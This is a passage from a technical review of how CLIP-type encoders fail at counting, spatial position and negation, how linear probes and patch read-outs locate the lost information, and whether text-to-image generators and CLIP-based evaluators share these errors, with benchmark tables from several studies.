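Fu and colleagues trained probes on every layer of several models and could detect the number of dots from early layers of the vision encoder onwards. They concluded that the weak models lose this information later, before producing an answer. But they trained the probes on dots of constant size, whose total area grows with their number, so the probes may have detected area rather than count.

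CLIP-type models do better on photographs with few objects. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCLIP models on 507 web photographs of two to ten objects, each with nine captions to choose from, such as "3 light bulbs". The models scored between 43% and 64%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The photographs came from LAION, on which these models were trained, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. Fine-tuning on counting also helps. According to *SITUATE* (2026), Paiss and colleagues (2023) used it to raise CLIP's accuracy on the original version of this benchmark from 33% to 50%, and to 76% after filtering and balancing the data.

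### Position

The What'sUp benchmark includes 412 photographs that show only two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. The four relations are equally common, so guessing would score 25%. Kamath and colleagues tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, which scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Left and right were harder than on and under.

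A good score on such a test can be misleading, because some captions are more plausible than others whatever the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Readout Blindness* by rerunning each test with every image replaced by an unrelated one. On a test of who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3% with the right images and 88.5% with the wrong ones, so having the right images made little difference. On left/right captions from the VG-Relation benchmark, accuracy with the wrong images stayed near 50%, so plausibility helps little there.

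On those left/right captions, with the correct images, CLIP scored 49.6%, MetaCLIP 50.3%, DFN5B 50.5% and SigLIP 2 50.0%. Three CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle word order and relations scored between 48.8% and 51.3%. Two versions of BLIP, the base of ImageReward, also scored about 50%, although their matching head processes image and text together.

Li and colleagues prove that some scoring rules must fail on relative position, however good the encoder is. If a score depends only on which words occur, "a cup left of a plate" and "a plate left of a cup" always get the same score. Adding symmetric relations between image patches, such as distance, does not help, because the distance from cup to plate equals the distance from plate to cup.

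CLIP's text encoder takes account of word order, so the proof does not cover its cosine score or explain its failure. In Li and colleagues' tests, swapping the two nouns changed the caption's vector and never produced a tie, but the wrong caption scored higher about half the time. The failure could lie in the image vector, the caption vector or the match between them.

### Discarded, or out of reach

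Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, looked for where the information is lost. An image encoder first computes a grid of patch features, one for each small square of the image, and then pools them into the single vector used for the cosine score. Pooling may discard the information about which object is on the left, or the vector may still contain it in a direction that no caption's vector points to.

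To separate these cases, they compared each photograph I with its mirror image FI. They split the image vector z into a part that mirroring leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it reverses:

$$z^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(I) + z(FI)\right), \qquad z^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(I) - z(FI)\right)$$

For any caption vector t, the scores of a photograph I and its mirror image FI differ by 2⟨z⁻, t⟩. A cosine score, or any other linear readout, can therefore use only z⁻ to tell the two apart.

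A linear probe on z⁻ recovered the left/right relation in What'sUp photographs with 77% to 99% accuracy across ten encoders. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou kept all photographs of one object pair together when they split the data, so the probe could not simply memorise objects. They then tested whether each encoder's own score for a caption was higher with the photograph than with its mirror image. Because an encoder may give unflipped photographs higher scores whatever the caption, they repeated the test with the opposite caption and counted only the difference. DFN-B had seemed to succeed at 63.1%, but it reached 62.1% with the opposite caption. After this correction, all ten encoders were at chance.

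The information was still in the patch features too. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured the horizontal position of an object with text vector t by

$$m_x(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\,\langle p_j, t\rangle$$

Here p_j is the feature of patch j and x_j its horizontal coordinate, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The score for "A left of B" is m_x(B) − m_x(A), up to a positive scaling factor. This patch read-out has no trained parameters and got 89% to 99% of the same mirror comparisons right.

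The table gives the results for eight of the ten encoders, in percent. Chance is 50 in every column. The last column comes from a second experiment with composite images.

| Encoder | Own score, photographs | Probe on z⁻, photographs | Patch read-out, photographs | Probe on image vector, composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.0 | 77.1 | 95.1 | 50.7 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 50.0 | 87.8 | 94.2 | 47.0 |
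| MetaCLIP-B | 51.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 50.3 |
| DFN-B | 51.0 | 82.5 | 94.2 | 52.0 |
| SigLIP 2 B | 49.0 | 86.3 | 99.0 | 55.0 |
| SigLIP 2 so400m | 50.0 | 93.7 | 99.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 50.0 | 99.0 | 95.1 | 54.0 |
| RN50-CLIP | 47.1 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 58.7 |

To test whether poorly chosen captions explained the failure of the encoders' own scores, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for each encoder. They chose the best caption pair using half of the object pairs and tested it on the rest. Nine encoders stayed near chance. For the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the search found captions that reached a median of 67.8%.

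A simple model accounts for these results. Let δ be the difference between two caption vectors. The sign of δ · z then decides which caption wins for an image with vector z. Let m be the gap between the average of δ · z over "left" images and its average over "right" images, and s its standard deviation within each group. If the values in each group are normally distributed and the two averages lie equally far from zero, then

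$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{2s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ordinary captions δ is almost at right angles to the direction that separates left from right in the images, so the fraction is close to zero and the accuracy close to 50%. The formula predicted the observed left/right accuracies to within 1.6 points on average. With the best possible δ it gives 93.5% for the same image vectors.

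Mostajabdaveh and Zhou made the composite images by pasting two objects onto a plain background and rotating the arrangement in 90-degree steps. A probe on the image vector distinguished horizontal from vertical arrangements at least 99.8% of the time, but on nine of the ten encoders it could not identify which object was on which side. More flexible classifiers did no better. They did recover an artificial signal of the same strength when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou planted one in the vectors, so the classifiers were probably not at fault. The patch read-out identified the correct one of four arrangements 81% to 99% of the time, so for these images pooling had discarded the information about which object was on which side.

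The two experiments' results may differ because their images vary in different ways. In the photographs, only one object moves, so the occupied parts of the frame change along with the spatial relation. In the composites, the two objects swap places, so the same parts of the frame are always occupied. A probe on the photographs may therefore rely partly on which parts of the frame are occupied rather than on which object is on which side.

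Results on crowded scenes look more like those on the composites. On VSR, a benchmark of everyday photographs, probes on the image vector scored 47.5% to 52.7%, while the patch read-out scored 72% to 75% on a subset of frequent object pairs. Li and colleagues independently built a similar read-out that compares the average positions of the two objects. Without training, it raised CLIP's accuracy on their left/right captions from 49.6% to 90.5%. On the four-way What'sUp test, it scored only 31.6% with CLIP but 74.3% with SigLIP 2, whose patch features locate objects better.

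Newer encoders have improved their patch features but not their image-text similarity scores. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes SigLIP 2's added training objectives, including captioning and masked-region prediction, which tie words to particular parts of the image. SigLIP 2's similarity score still does not distinguish left from right.

### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) presents NegBench, the best-known benchmark for negation. In its multiple-choice part, an encoder chooses among four captions of the forms "This image includes A", "This image does not include B" and "This image includes A but not B". Guessing would give 25%, and the best result in the main comparison was 39%, by OpenAI's CLIP on photographs from the COCO dataset. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP got 82%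 right when the correct caption was affirmative but only 3% when it was a plain negation. Larger CLIP models and two newer encoders, SigLIP and AIMV2, did no better.

An accuracy of 3% is far below guessing, so the errors must be systematic. If the encoder largely ignores "not", then for a photograph of a dog the false caption "does not include a dog" scores almost as high as "includes a dog". It scores much higher than the true caption "does not include a cat", which names an animal that isn't in the photograph.

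Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern with attributes. They cropped single objects from photographs and wrote four captions for each, in the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". Three of the four denied an attribute the object had. OpenCLIP models chose the correct caption 11.5% to 13.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers tested negated objects, CLIP was right only on the images in which it failed to recognize the object. Better recognition therefore makes such a model worse at negation. Given the prompt "no spoon", an evaluator that behaves this way would score highest the images in which it most strongly detects a spoon.

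*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) tested CLIP on an easier task, using pairs such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the true sentence higher 68.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both sentences name the same object, so even a small effect of "no" can decide between them. In NegBench, that effect has to outweigh the difference between naming a present object and an absent one. Among images that did show the named object, accuracy rose to 85% when Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only those in which it filled at least a tenth of the picture.

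Quantmeyer and colleagues also traced "no" through the text encoder. They ran the encoder on the plain sentence but replaced its internal vector, at one layer and one word position, with the vector from the negated sentence. They measured how much of the difference between the two sentences' scores this swap reproduced. In the first three layers almost all of the effect was at the word "no" itself, and at the fourth layer it moved towards the end of the sentence, where CLIP forms its summary vector. The attention heads that respond to "no" did so equally whether CLIP got the case right or wrong, so a failure to detect the word does not explain the errors.

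Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions. At the fourth layer of the text encoder, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for all three CLIP models tested. However, a classifier can do this by detecting words such as "no", without using any information about what they exclude. *Not Just What's There* (2026) similarly found that a sentence and its negation lie close together in CLIP's text space but look separable.

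Stronger evidence comes from what happened when Sammani and colleagues used the classifier's direction to change CLIP's behaviour. At every layer they moved the summary vector h some way towards the unit vector w that points to negation:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, w$$

In a search of 25,000 photographs with 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier, the share of top results that met the query rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by Qwen3-VL-32B. Nearly half were still wrong. CLIP's weights stayed the same, so its text encoder must already have contained some usable information about negation.

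### What captions leave out

A possible cause of all three failures is that people seldom mention number, position or absence when they caption images. Kamath and colleagues call this reporting bias and explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which hold that speakers say what is relevant and no more than necessary. Someone posting a picture of two pets is likely to write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left or which animals are absent.

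They searched several large caption collections for words such as "left of", "not" and the numbers from two to ten, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to remove false ones such as "jeans under $25". They estimate that 1.7% of captions in LAION-2B state a number visible in the image, 0.1% a position and 0.1% a negation. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. These figures are rough because they depend on a short list of words.

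The table shows OpenCLIP models' percentage scores on the three tests. In the last row, the training data also included captions translated from other languages into English.

| Model | Counting | Position | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 11.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 11.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 12.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 60.0 | 26.0 | 13.2 |
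| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, with translated captions | 23.3 | 27.4 | 15.5 |

Human annotators got all of these right. To see whether scale would close the gap, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image–caption pairs. Counting, the skill that captions mention most often, improved most with scale, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute. Negation improved very slightly and position not at all.

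Kamath and colleagues take the result with translated captions to mean that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. This goes further than the evidence, because negation rose by four points and they did not count how often the translated captions state numbers or positions. The large drop in counting may have another cause, since the test photographs came from LAION and a model trained on a different mix of data may have seen fewer of them.

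What annotators mention in captions depends heavily on their instructions. Kamath and colleagues gave annotators the same 100 photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Under COCO's instructions, which don't request positions, numbers or negations, 8 captions stated a position, 23 a number and 2 a negation. Under those for PixMo, a newer dataset, which request counts and positions, 21 captions stated a position, 43 a number and 12 a negation. When the instructions explicitly requested negations, as well as numbers, positions and events before or after the picture, 14 captions stated a position, 39 a number and 52 a negation. Asking only for longer captions roughly doubled the share with numbers and positions but produced no negations.

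To test whether such captions would help a model, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of examples but only 6.9% on counting, it reached 50.7%. The effect is real but small. Because LLaVA is a vision-language model, the experiment does not show that a CLIP-type encoder would also improve.

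### Comparing the proposed causes

There are two alternative explanations to reporting bias. The first is that a single vector may be too small or too rigid to hold objects, attributes, relations and negations at once. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cite a proof by Kang and colleagues (2025) that no CLIP-like shared space can represent spatial relations together with any one of content, attribute binding and negation. The second is that the training objective is at fault, because the objects a caption names are nearly always enough to match it to its image within a batch. Kamath and colleagues add that CLIP can therefore ignore positions, numbers and negations even in the rare captions that state them.

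The single vector can explain the failures in the composites and in crowded scenes, where probes on it find nothing. It cannot fully explain the failures on clean photographs, where the vector contains the answer but the score is still at chance. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found a similar gap for attributes. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors could tell whether a scene contained an object with an unusual combination of colour and shape, with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but matching images with captions did no better than guessing.

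A lack of captions that state positions does not seem to be the main cause. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images and varied the share of captions with a true spatial relation, up to 100%. Left/right accuracy averaged 50.0% and did not rise with that share. Even when every caption stated a relation, the text vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

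They then put each example's exact left/right counterpart in the same batch, so that the model could no longer match images to captions by their objects alone. Accuracy stayed between 47% and 53%. Fine-tuning an already trained CLIP on 256,000 pairs did not help either. These experiments used about a thousandth as many images as OpenAI used to train CLIP, so a larger experiment might still succeed. In an earlier study with synthetic images, fine-tuning on swapped pairs had raised left/right accuracy from 49% to 56–57%.

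Negation responds better to training, and the effects of captions and training objective on it can be separated. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about ten million images with ordinary captions, and its accuracy on COCO multiple-choice questions fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. When they used negated captions for the same images, accuracy rose to 47.3%. Also training CLIP to choose among four nearly identical captions raised it to 54.4%, although ordinary image search became slightly worse. Captions and objective therefore both matter for negation. Better data also improves counting, but changing the captions and objective has so far done little to help encoders distinguish left from right.

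### What this means for an evaluator on the same encoder

CLIPScore does not penalize a misplaced cup, whether pooling has discarded the cup's position or the image vector still contains it in a form the score cannot use. The difference matters to someone who wants to repair the evaluator. If the vector still contains the position, a small network trained on that vector could recover it, much as the LAION aesthetic predictor estimates visual appeal from CLIP features. If pooling has discarded it, no network trained on the vector can recover it, and the repair requires the patch features, a retrained encoder or a different one.

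Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested the patch read-out as a repair by searching 118,287 photographs for queries such as "a dog left of a sofa". They compared each correct image with others that showed the same two kinds of object in reversed positions. The encoders alone scored the correct image higher 51% to 53% of the time, and adding the read-out raised this to 81–96%. But the read-out works only if it is given each object's intended position. When a parser had to extract this from freely worded queries, average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%, mostly because the parser could not interpret the sentence.

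Two evaluators can share an encoder and still have different blind spots. CLIPScore and LLaVA-1.5 both build on CLIP image encoders, but CLIPScore takes the cosine similarity of pooled vectors, while LLaVA-1.5 receives the patch features. CLIP's own score was 49.6% accurate on left/right captions, and Li and colleagues measured 65.8% for LLaVA-1.5 on the same captions. Two evaluators that use the pooled vector and the cosine score are much more likely to misjudge the same images.

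Stable Diffusion does not use CLIP's image encoder, so the two image-side failures that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou identified cannot make it draw the cup in the wrong place. A generator and CLIPScore share a source of error only where the text vectors lack a distinction. The vectors for "left" and "right" differ only slightly in the public encoders, with cosine similarities of 0.972 to 0.996. A generator could in principle learn to use that difference, as the gains from better captions in the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments suggest.

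## Whether generators fail where their encoder fails

Researchers can only find out whether generators use such small differences between text vectors by looking at the images. An early test in 2023 linked CLIP's failures to wrong images, but many of the same prompts also failed on generators without CLIP. Since then, generators have become much better at placing objects and somewhat better at counting them, but they still often draw what a prompt excludes.

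### From similar vectors to wrong images

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a program that searches for prompts on which CLIP-based generators should fail. If a generator draws the same image for two prompts that mean different things, at least one of the images is wrong. Drawing images is slow, so MultiMon compares text vectors. It searches two large collections of sentences, one of them the COCO captions, for pairs that CLIP's text encoder places close together but that have a cosine similarity below 0.7 under a second text model, DistilRoBERTa. COCO's 617,000 captions alone yielded more than two million such pairs.

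MultiMon then gives the 150 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity to a language model, which describes the kinds of failure they have in common. GPT-4 described 14, including negation, spatial relations, number, quantifiers ("few" and "many") and who does what to whom. It then wrote 82 new pairs for each description, and Tong and colleagues counted a pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. All the negation pairs succeeded, as did 90% of the pairs about spatial relations and 72% of those about number, but only 1% of those about words with two meanings. When asked to guess CLIP's failures without seeing any pairs, GPT-4 named only two of the 14, so it was not simply repeating what it had read about CLIP.

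Tong and colleagues tested whether such prompts lead to wrong images, using 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that starts from random COCO pairs but otherwise works the same way. For each pair, one of four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1) made an image from each prompt. Two of the authors, who did not know which pairs came from MultiMon, judged whether each image matched the first prompt, the second or neither. A pair counted as a failure if they chose the wrong prompt or "neither" for at least one image. 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, compared with 20.5% of the baseline's.

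The baseline shows that these generators do not fail on most prompts of this general kind, but it does not establish that CLIP caused the failures on MultiMon's pairs. Those pairs often differ only in a number or a "no", whereas a typical baseline pair describes a woman painting a landscape and a landscape painting on a wall. Differences in a number or a "no" could be harder for a generator to draw with any encoder. The share of failures also rose with CLIP similarity, but the most similar pairs presumably came mostly from MultiMon, so this trend does not establish that CLIP was the cause either.

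### The same prompts without CLIP

A better control is to give the prompts to generators with other text encoders. Tong and colleagues tried DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and DALL-E 3, whose text encoder OpenAI has not disclosed. They used 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper, such as "a kitchen without refrigerator" and "a birthday cake with 7 candles". DeepFloyd failed on 70.8% and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%. Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 27, so some prompts presumably had several images or none. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 50% to 85%.

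These rates are not directly comparable with the 80% for CLIP-based generators, which is a rate for pairs of images. If the two images in a pair fail independently, 80% for pairs corresponds to 55% for single images. Generators without CLIP therefore seem to have failed at least as often. But the researchers picked the 27 prompts because a generator had got them wrong, so these prompts may be harder than MultiMon's average prompt. A fair comparison would rerun the CLIP-based generators on the same 27 prompts and run the other two generators on the baseline's prompts.

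Tong and colleagues also ran MultiMon from scratch on T5 and found eight kinds of failure. Six also occur in CLIP, including errors with negation and with who does what to whom. The other two, errors with pronouns and with the time of day, were specific to T5. Prompts of these two kinds, such as "a playground full of kids in the evening", failed on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, but not on Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP. This comparison rests on a few chosen images, but it is the paper's best evidence that an encoder can cause a generator's errors, because the failures did not occur in the generator with a different encoder.

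For most of CLIP's failures, changing the encoder did not help, so shared weights cannot be the only cause. Tong and colleagues suspect gaps in the encoders' training data. But T5 was trained only on text, so its gaps did not come from the image captions used to train CLIP. Captions could still matter at a later stage, because the network that draws the image also learns from captioned images, and people rarely mention positions or absences in captions. Or some prompts may be hard for every generator, as some inputs are for every team in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. The experiment cannot separate these causes. If the cause is either the drawing network's captions or the difficulty of the prompts, a generator could share failures with an evaluator that has a completely different encoder.

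Tong and colleagues also warn about reusing components. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and related work found that systems that share training data fail on the same cases. So many image, video and 3D generators used CLIP in 2023 that one list of prompts produced errors in all of them. Tong and colleagues add that repairing CLIP would not fix these systems, because most would have to be retrained on its new vectors. They recommend testing widely reused components more thoroughly than others before release.

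### Counting with newer text encoders

Generators now use a wider range of text encoders, which makes it easier to compare them. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested counting in five generators. Their set-up always produces the same image from the same prompt and starting noise, so they could keep the noise and the object fixed and change only the number. People who never saw the prompts counted the objects. Among pairs of images whose counts differed, Yue and Vance measured how often the prompt with the larger number had produced more objects. A generator that ignores the number scores about 0.5.

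| Generator | Text encoder | Larger request gives more objects, 2 to 8 | Larger request gives more objects, 12 to 25 | Exact count, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| FLUX.2 klein (4B) | Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |

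For comparison, Yue and Vance simulated a generator whose counts center on the requested number but vary widely. It scored between 0.72 and 0.80 on requests from 12 to 25, although only 5–7% of its counts were exact. The two generators with language-model encoders reached that level, but the two that combine CLIP with T5 did not. Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP, did no worse than the two with T5, so adding T5 brought no visible gain. The generators also differ in size, age and training data, and each was tested on only 16 types of object, so the encoder may not explain the difference in scores.

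Yue and Vance found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does not lose the requested number in its encoder. A regression on the pooled CLIP vector correctly ordered 89% of pairs of large number words that it had not been trained on. But when prompts asked for 12 to 30 objects, the larger of two requests produced more objects only half the time, and changing the number altered the count about as much as changing the random seed. When they gave different numbers to CLIP and T5, the generator followed either one for small numbers and neither for large ones. Fine-tuning on 1,653 images with known counts brought no clear improvement when people counted the objects.

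The same generator can draw large groups. When Yue and Vance started it from a noisy picture of the right number of objects in a grid, people found that number in 59% of the images, compared with 4% when it had only the prompt. The generator lacks a link between large number words and counts, and a better encoder would not supply one by itself.

Some counting errors may have nothing to do with language. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, suggest that objects merge when too many compete for space. Suppose an image has room for M separate objects and the generator places n of them independently and at random, so that any that land in the same spot merge into one. With R for the number of occupied spots, the expected loss is

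$$E[n - R] = n - M\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{M}\right)^n\right] \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

With M = 100, a request for 10 objects loses 0.4 objects on average and a request for 50 loses 10.5. Consistent with this, prompts that asked for a grid gave more accurate counts than prompts that asked for a scene or a random arrangement. Errors of this kind would affect generators with unrelated encoders on the same prompts. But they cannot explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fails on requests for 12 to 25 objects. After Yue and Vance fine-tuned it on images with shuffled counts, it drew 33 to 36 objects for every request in that range, so the images had enough room for the number requested.

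All nine systems that Wadhwa and colleagues tested got worse as the requested number of objects rose towards 100. On their scale, where 1 means an exact count, none of the five commercial systems scored above 0.16 for requests over 75. The commercial images were made between January 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI's came from DALL-E 3, so they do not all represent current models. Stable Diffusion XL and the much newer FLUX.2-dev scored almost the same on requests up to 25, at 0.55 and 0.56. The scale measures relative error, which Yue and Vance consider a poor guide for counts above ten, because a generator that always drew sixteen objects would score well.

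### Position

Generators have improved most clearly at placing objects. On GenEval's position prompts, Stable Diffusion XL scored 15%, according to *DraCo* (2025). *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports 22% for FLUX.1-dev, 34% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 76% for Qwen-Image and 85% for the generator it introduces. Scores for counting, which GenEval tests only up to four objects, rose from 39% for Stable Diffusion XL to 89% for Qwen-Image.

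Better text encoders are only one possible reason the best generators no longer share CLIP's failure on simple position prompts. Better captions also helped in the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, and some developers now train their generators on rewards for correct positions. Evaluators that rely on CLIP-type similarity scores still have this failure, so their scores would hardly reflect the improvement.

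Harder spatial prompts remain difficult for the leading commercial generators. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests such systems on nine abilities, and under its strict scoring Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 out of 100 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0. The gain was large for prompts that require working something out before drawing, but very limited for spatial and 3D reasoning. If the main trouble with spatial prompts were understanding the text, rewriting should have helped there too.

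### Negation

Generators have made the least progress on negation. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 4,800 prompts about colour, material, direction, distance, relative size and depth. Each prompt contains up to two positive statements, which the image must match, and up to two negated ones, such as "a non-red cup" or a backpack that is "not above" a parking meter. Every object in the prompt must appear, so a generator cannot satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. A language model selected plausible combinations, because almost any picture of a cup would satisfy "a cup that is not flying".

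A detector-based judge checks each requirement separately. One model finds the objects, another outlines them, a third estimates depth, and fixed rules compare positions and sizes. For colour and material, SigLIP 2 compares the cropped object with a list of words. A "non-red" cup passes if red is not among the colours that match best, so SigLIP 2 never processes the negation. On 600 images, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single annotator agreed with the other two at 0.66. The researchers had tuned the judge's thresholds on 140 of those images, so the 0.72 may be slightly high.

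The table gives the percentage of images that met every requirement. Each generator produced four images per prompt, for a total of 211,200 across the eleven versions. The fourth column is the product of the first two, which is the rate expected for one statement of each kind if the two succeeded independently.

| Generator | One positive | One negated | One of each | Product | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
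| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | 35.7 | 44.3 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 17.2 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7 | 31.4 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 24.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9 | 47.5 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 26.6 |
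| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 21.8 | 30.2 | 26.6 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 26.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 | 22.8 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 | 27.8 | 32.7 | 31.4 |

All nine newer generators beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a single positive statement, but five of them do worse than it on a single negated one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably gets its 44% on negated statements by accident, since a generator that often fails to make a cup red on request will also often fail to make it red when the prompt is for a non-red cup. As generators get better at drawing whatever a prompt mentions, they lose these accidental passes unless they also learn what "non-" means.

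The most common error was drawing the forbidden thing, which accounted for 41.5% of the 280,067 failed statements. On average, the generators got a requested colour right 85% of the time and avoided a forbidden one 31% of the time. If they had ignored "non-" completely, they would have avoided the forbidden colour at most 15% of the time, so the prefix has some effect. CLIP makes the same kind of error on negated captions.

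Negation made little difference to pass rates for distance (45.8% for positive statements, 43.2% for negated ones), but the distance wording may not have affected the images in either case. The judge treats "near" and "far from" as exact opposites, so a generator unaffected by these words would pass about half the time. Among images with the right objects, negated distance statements passed 48% of the time. The depth result is also hard to interpret. Negated statements did slightly better than positive ones, but in over half of the passes the judge could not determine which object was in front.

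Newer text encoders have not solved the problem. On a single negated statement, Qwen-Image with its Qwen2.5-VL encoder scored lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with CLIP and T5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has trouble with negation when it answers questions about images. Elfatairy and colleagues tested it on positive and negated forms of the same statement, such as whether a bench is wooden and whether it is non-wooden. The two answers should always differ, but the model's differed for only 41% of statements. A judge built on this model could therefore pass the wrong images that Qwen-Image draws, at least if its questions contain the negation. The link is not certain, because the vectors that Qwen-Image receives may contain a distinction that Qwen2.5-VL fails to use in its own answers.

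Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a CLIP model that other researchers had trained on negated captions. The overall score rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is within the 0.7-point margin of error. The two versions also differed in a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect. Still, the result fits Tong and colleagues' warning that repairing CLIP would not repair generators that had learned from the old vectors.

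### Several constraints in one prompt

Real prompts often combine these difficulties. The survey Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, claims that generators then do worse than their separate abilities would predict. It measures this by dividing the probability F of satisfying the whole prompt by the product of the separate probabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{F}{F_{\text{count}}\,F_{\text{space}}\,F_{\text{negation}}}$$

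If the constraints do not affect one another, ρ is 1. In the survey's illustration, a generator satisfies each of three constraints 70% of the time. Without interference, it would satisfy all three 34% of the time, but interference (ρ = 0.58) reduces this to 20%.

The benchmark results above allow a rough test of this claim, with ρ calculated by dividing "one of each" by the product. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a ρ of 0.61, close to the survey's illustration, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 0.65. Qwen-Image reaches 0.88, FLUX.2-klein-9B 0.95 and Z-Image-Turbo 0.99. Some generators therefore show interference, while others show almost none. The test is only rough because both statements in a prompt are of the same type, such as colour, and averaging over easy and hard types can push ρ up or down. Even without interference, accuracy falls quickly as constraints are added. With two positive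 and two negated statements, no generator got more than 8.4% of images right.

Vatsa and colleagues blame the generators' failures partly on attention, which uses continuous weights and, in their view, is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. The newer results do not support so strong a claim. Qwen-Image, a transformer that depends on attention, places most objects correctly on GenEval and almost always draws more objects as the requested number rises from two to eight. Attention may still partly explain why counts above ten go wrong.

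They also attribute the generators' failures to the rarity of negation in training captions, citing rates of about 0.4% for COCO and 0.6% for LAION-400M. Rarity in web captions cannot fully explain the failures, because captions state positions just as rarely, and generators have since learned to handle positions. Kamath and colleagues found that longer captions state more positions but still no absences, so the detailed captions on which developers now train may have taught generators about position while negation stayed as rare as before. Elfatairy and colleagues expect that progress on negation will require training on examples that contain it.

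## What happens to scores when the evaluator's encoder changes

Scoring the same images with a different evaluator is a direct way to test how much a result depends on the evaluator's encoder. In several experiments, this changed which generator scored better. Such a change can have two causes, though, and most of the experiments measure only their combined effect.

### Favouring a generator and missing its errors

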